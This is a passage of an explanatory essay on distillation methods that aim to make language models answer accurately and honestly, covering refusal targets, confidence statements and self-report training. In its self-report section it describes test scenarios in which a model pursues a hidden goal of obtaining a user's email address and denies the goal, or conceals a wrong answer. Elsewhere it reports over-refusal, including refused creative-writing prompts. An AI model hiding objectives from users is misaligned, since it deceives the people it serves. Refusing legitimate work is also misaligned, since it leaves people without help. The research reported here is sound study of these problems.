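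Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the student's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, answering has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). This is greater than zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

Kalai and colleagues start from the other end, with a threshold *t*, and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

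| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score at 50% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −4 | −1 |

A student that gives "Okafor" a 50% chance of being the conductor's successor should answer if mistakes carry no penalty and decline if they lose 3 points. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in each question's instructions, so that one model can adjust to any confidence threshold. They also want established benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the main rankings still favoured guessing.

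The argument applies to distillation when a developer picks the student with the highest accuracy, or trains it further with a reward for correct answers. Imitation training doesn't score the student for declining to answer, but leaving refusals out of the training set has much the same effect.

A penalty for mistakes doesn't make the student state what it believes. If the student treats the conductor as alive but gives a 95% chance that the benchmark will accept "She died in March", that answer has the best expected score even when an answer marked wrong loses 9 points. The penalty discourages answers that the student is unsure the benchmark will accept, so it helps mainly with questions whose answers the student doesn't know.

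### Stating a level of confidence

A confidence target lets the student give an answer and state how confident it is. For questions the model had answered correctly nine times in ten, Yang and colleagues used a target such as "I'm about 90% confident to answer the question correctly", followed by the answer. For questions it had never answered correctly, the target was still an apology. In their results, stating the confidence improved refusals and preserved accuracy slightly better than "I don't know" targets alone.

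They didn't test whether the stated confidence matched how often the model was right. The study that replaced a teacher's near-certainty with the student's own success rate suggests that training on such targets can bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. Without such training, stated confidence can be a weak guide to whether the model is right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, which tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number.

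A student's success rate can also differ from its confidence. A student that always says the conductor is alive has a success rate of zero, but its consistent answers suggest that it is certain. Training it to report low confidence makes it a safer source but not more honest about its own view. On questions where a student's answers vary because it doesn't know, the success rate matches its confidence much better.

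### Soft targets

Soft targets also express uncertainty, but the uncertainty is the teacher's. Nguyen and colleagues add the loss on the teacher's probabilities to the ordinary loss on the reference answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

α sets how much weight the teacher's probabilities get. With α at 1, the share of one-sentence news summaries consistent with the article rose from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a second set of articles, another measure of factual content fell from 80.7% to 78.0% for Llama. The experiment didn't measure whether the students stated what they believed.

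For a verified fact, soft targets may differ little from hard ones. A teacher given the announcement might assign "Okafor" 99%, and the student would learn the same confidence. Without the announcement, the teacher might spread its probability over three names. Those targets would better suit a student that doesn't know the answer, but they would no longer convey the verified answer.

SEAL, a 2025 method described in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, moves part of the target probability to a refusal token when the student's most likely next token differs from the target token. If the student favours "Lindqvist" and the verified answer is "Okafor", for example, the target might become 80% "Okafor" and 20% refusal. However, the tokens can also differ because the student would have worded the same answer differently. Deciding at every token also makes it harder to encourage refusals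 without losing correct answers.

### Naming the check in the answer

The developer can change what the answer asserts instead of how certain it sounds. The target for the conductor becomes "A search of obituaries in October found that she died in March." The teacher already has the source and the date of the search, so adding them takes little work. The answer gives the user the same fact as the plain target.

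The new target helps honesty most when the student disbelieves the fact. The student has a belief about whether the conductor is alive, but probably none about what a search in October found. With the new target, it therefore has to learn something it doesn't know instead of something it rejects. Once it believes the search had this result, it can give this answer honestly, and it has a reason to revise its belief about the conductor.

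Imitation may not produce that belief, and the student may also cite searches that never took place, which would be worse than a plain guess. A developer could test for this by asking about people outside the training set and counting how often the student cites a search. Adding questions whose answers nobody checked, with targets that don't claim a search, should reduce the problem. But if the two kinds of question look alike, the student can learn to distinguish them only by memorising individual questions.

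### Learning to report a false answer

The methods so far change the student's first answer. Self-report fine-tuning adds a second answer, in which the model says whether the first was true. For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on the assistant's first answers as well as its honest replies, so they deliberately taught it some wrong answers along with the admissions.

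The tests included tasks far from the model's training. In one, the model acted as a tutor with secret instructions to obtain the user's email address and never reveal this aim. When asked directly about a hidden objective in four such tasks, the original model always denied having one, while the trained model almost always admitted it. When it had no hidden objective, the trained model falsely claimed one at most 1% of the time. It was no less likely to pursue the objective it had been given, so the training changed what it disclosed but left its other conduct largely the same.

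In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to keep this benefit without teaching the model wrong answers. They compared two versions of the training on GPT-4.1. One used externally supplied wrong answers that the model had never chosen in ten attempts, and the other used mistakes it had made itself. They then tested both trained models with instructions to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. The first model admitted wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it disowned right ones, compared with 5 points for the second. The first was also much better at revealing hidden objectives.

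Accuracy fell, however. On factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, the version trained on supplied wrong answers erred 48% of the time, the version trained with the recipe from *Spilling the Beans* 43%, and the version trained on its own mistakes 11%. The original model erred on 9% in the same test, presumably because its answers vary between attempts. By these measures, training made the model more honest about itself but much less accurate, the reverse of the risk in distillation.

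One possible explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes. Training it to disown them would then teach it to report what is true rather than what it believes. When the wrong answer is supplied, admitting that it is wrong is more likely to match what the model believes. To test the role of belief, Chaurasia and colleagues compared mistakes that the model made in 13% of attempts with others that it made in 65%. The results on hidden objectives were nearly the same, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. The second version also hadn't learned to reject only its own answers, since both versions rejected other people's wrong answers 89% of the time.

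The comparison used only one model and mostly one random seed, and the test of belief was small. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the version with supplied wrong answers is suitable only for auditing. A developer could apply that version to a separate copy of a distilled student and ask the copy which of its verified answers it thinks are true. The copy's replies would need further tests before anyone could trust them, because distillation has trained it on those same facts.

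### When the estimate of knowledge is wrong

Filtering, refusal and confidence targets all depend on an estimate of what the student knows, and the rule for marking its answers can change that estimate a great deal. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, Llama never gave a correct answer to 66.75% of general questions when answers had to match the reference exactly, but the share was 47.74% when another language model judged their meaning. For science questions, the shares were 40.00% and 14.38%. Exact matching agreed with a human reader on 63.2% of responses to general questions, and the judging model agreed on 93.4%. A developer who used exact matching would mark many answers as unknown merely because of their wording.

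Even a perfect marking rule would miss facts that the student has stored but can't recall. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* acknowledges that these differ from facts the student never stored, but treats both as unknown. "I don't know" targets then teach the student to deny knowledge that plain verified answers might have helped it state. This matters most for strong models, where failed recall accounts for most factual errors.

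Mistakes in estimating what the student knows can lead to many unnecessary refusals. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that basic refusal training lowered accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. They blame two conflicts. Two questions that the student represents in nearly the same way can have an answer as the target for one and a refusal for the other. The student's knowledge also changes during training, while the targets stay fixed.

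To show the second conflict, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. Among questions where the model had initially given the correct answer a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%, though this figure counts any rise, however small. A refusal target written before training would teach the student to decline questions it was starting to get right.

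Recall Rewrite has similar side effects. On a test where half the questions contained invented concepts and so had no answer, its student declined 79.1% of those questions, compared with 50.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But 37.4% of its refusals were to questions that had answers. The student also refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

Even with a perfect estimate of the student's knowledge, training the student only on what it already believes would leave its false beliefs in place. Such a method doesn't help a developer who distils in order to update what the student believes.

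### Better estimates, and teaching the fact first

Some of these errors are avoidable. Zhu and colleagues first give the student a round of practice on facts it knows, then remove refusal targets for questions on which it improved. They also measure the student's certainty separately from its correctness, by how similar its sampled answers are. They then choose the questions with the least certain answers from the remaining failures as refusal targets. This would tend to leave out the conductor example, which the student answers consistently, and keep questions on which it has no settled view, so a refusal is more likely to be honest. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) goes further and builds its training set from the model's internal beliefs, although any reading of those beliefs has its own errors.

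The developer can also run the external check only when the student declines to answer, so 30 refusals in 100 questions would require 30 searches instead of 100. The user then gets a verified answer to those questions, and the student asserts nothing it doesn't believe. This doesn't catch sincere mistakes, because a student that is wrongly sure the conductor is alive won't decline.

For those, the most direct reply is to teach the fact first and the answer afterwards. *Stick to What You Know* describes a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that trains a model on texts containing the relevant facts before the usual fine-tuning on answers. In distillation, a developer could follow these steps:

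1. Sort the questions by the student's prior state.
2. Train the student on varied documents about the facts that it doesn't know or disbelieves.
3. Test whether it uses each fact in tasks that don't ask for the fact directly.
4. Train it to give the plain answer only where it passes, and write a refusal or an attributed answer for the rest.

The order matters because training on the answer first would make direct questions useless as a test of belief. In the earlier invented example, the student knew 55 of 100 answers, had no view on 25 and disbelieved 20. Suppose the documents lead it to believe 20 of the unknown answers and 14 of the disbelieved ones. It can then give 89 plain answers honestly, say "I don't know" to 5 questions and attribute its answers to the other 6 to the search. If it believes the search took place, it gives 95 correct answers without contradicting its beliefs. Training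 it on all 100 plain answers would give 5 more correct answers, but 11 of the 100 wouldn't match what it believes.

This calculation uses convenient numbers and assumes that the test in the third step makes no mistakes. At the prices Slocum and colleagues give for 10,000 documents per fact, teaching those 45 facts would cost between $180 and $900. Training on the documents may also disturb what the student knows about similar subjects, although keeping the student close to a frozen copy of itself can limit this. For a fact that matters to few users, it may be cheaper to let the student decline and run the search.

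### The methods and the four kinds of answer

The table compares each method with the student's behaviour before training, when it guessed at answers it didn't know. It assumes the developer judges what the student knows by sampling its answers. Several entries, especially those for disbelieved answers, are based on the reasoning above rather than direct measurements.

| Target | Known and said | Known but unsaid | Unknown | Disbelieved |
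|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verified answer | Little change | Accuracy and honesty rise | Accuracy rises; honesty rises only if a belief forms | Accuracy rises; honesty falls unless the belief changes |
| Only answers the student already gives | Little change | Usually left out, so the answer stays unsaid | Left out; the student may still guess | Left out; the sincere error remains |
| "I don't know" after failed attempts | Accuracy falls if the student declines too often | No gain in accuracy; the student denies what it knows | Lucky guesses disappear; honesty rises | No gain in accuracy; the student denies its view |
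| Answer with confidence set by success rate | Accuracy holds; confidence is informative | Confidence is too low, or the student declines | Honesty rises if the student admits doubt | Confidence is lower than the student's own |
| Teacher's soft targets | Little change | Much like the plain answer | The student may copy the teacher's certainty | Much like the plain answer |
| Answer that names the check | Accuracy holds; honest if the student believes the check took place | Accuracy rises; honest on the same condition | Accuracy rises; honest on the same condition | Accuracy rises; honest on the same condition, even if the old belief remains |
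| Fact first, answer afterwards | Unnecessary | May help recall | Accuracy and honesty rise where the fact becomes a belief | Accuracy rises; honesty holds where the belief changes |
| Self-report with supplied wrong answers | Accuracy falls sharply; admissions of false answers rise | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
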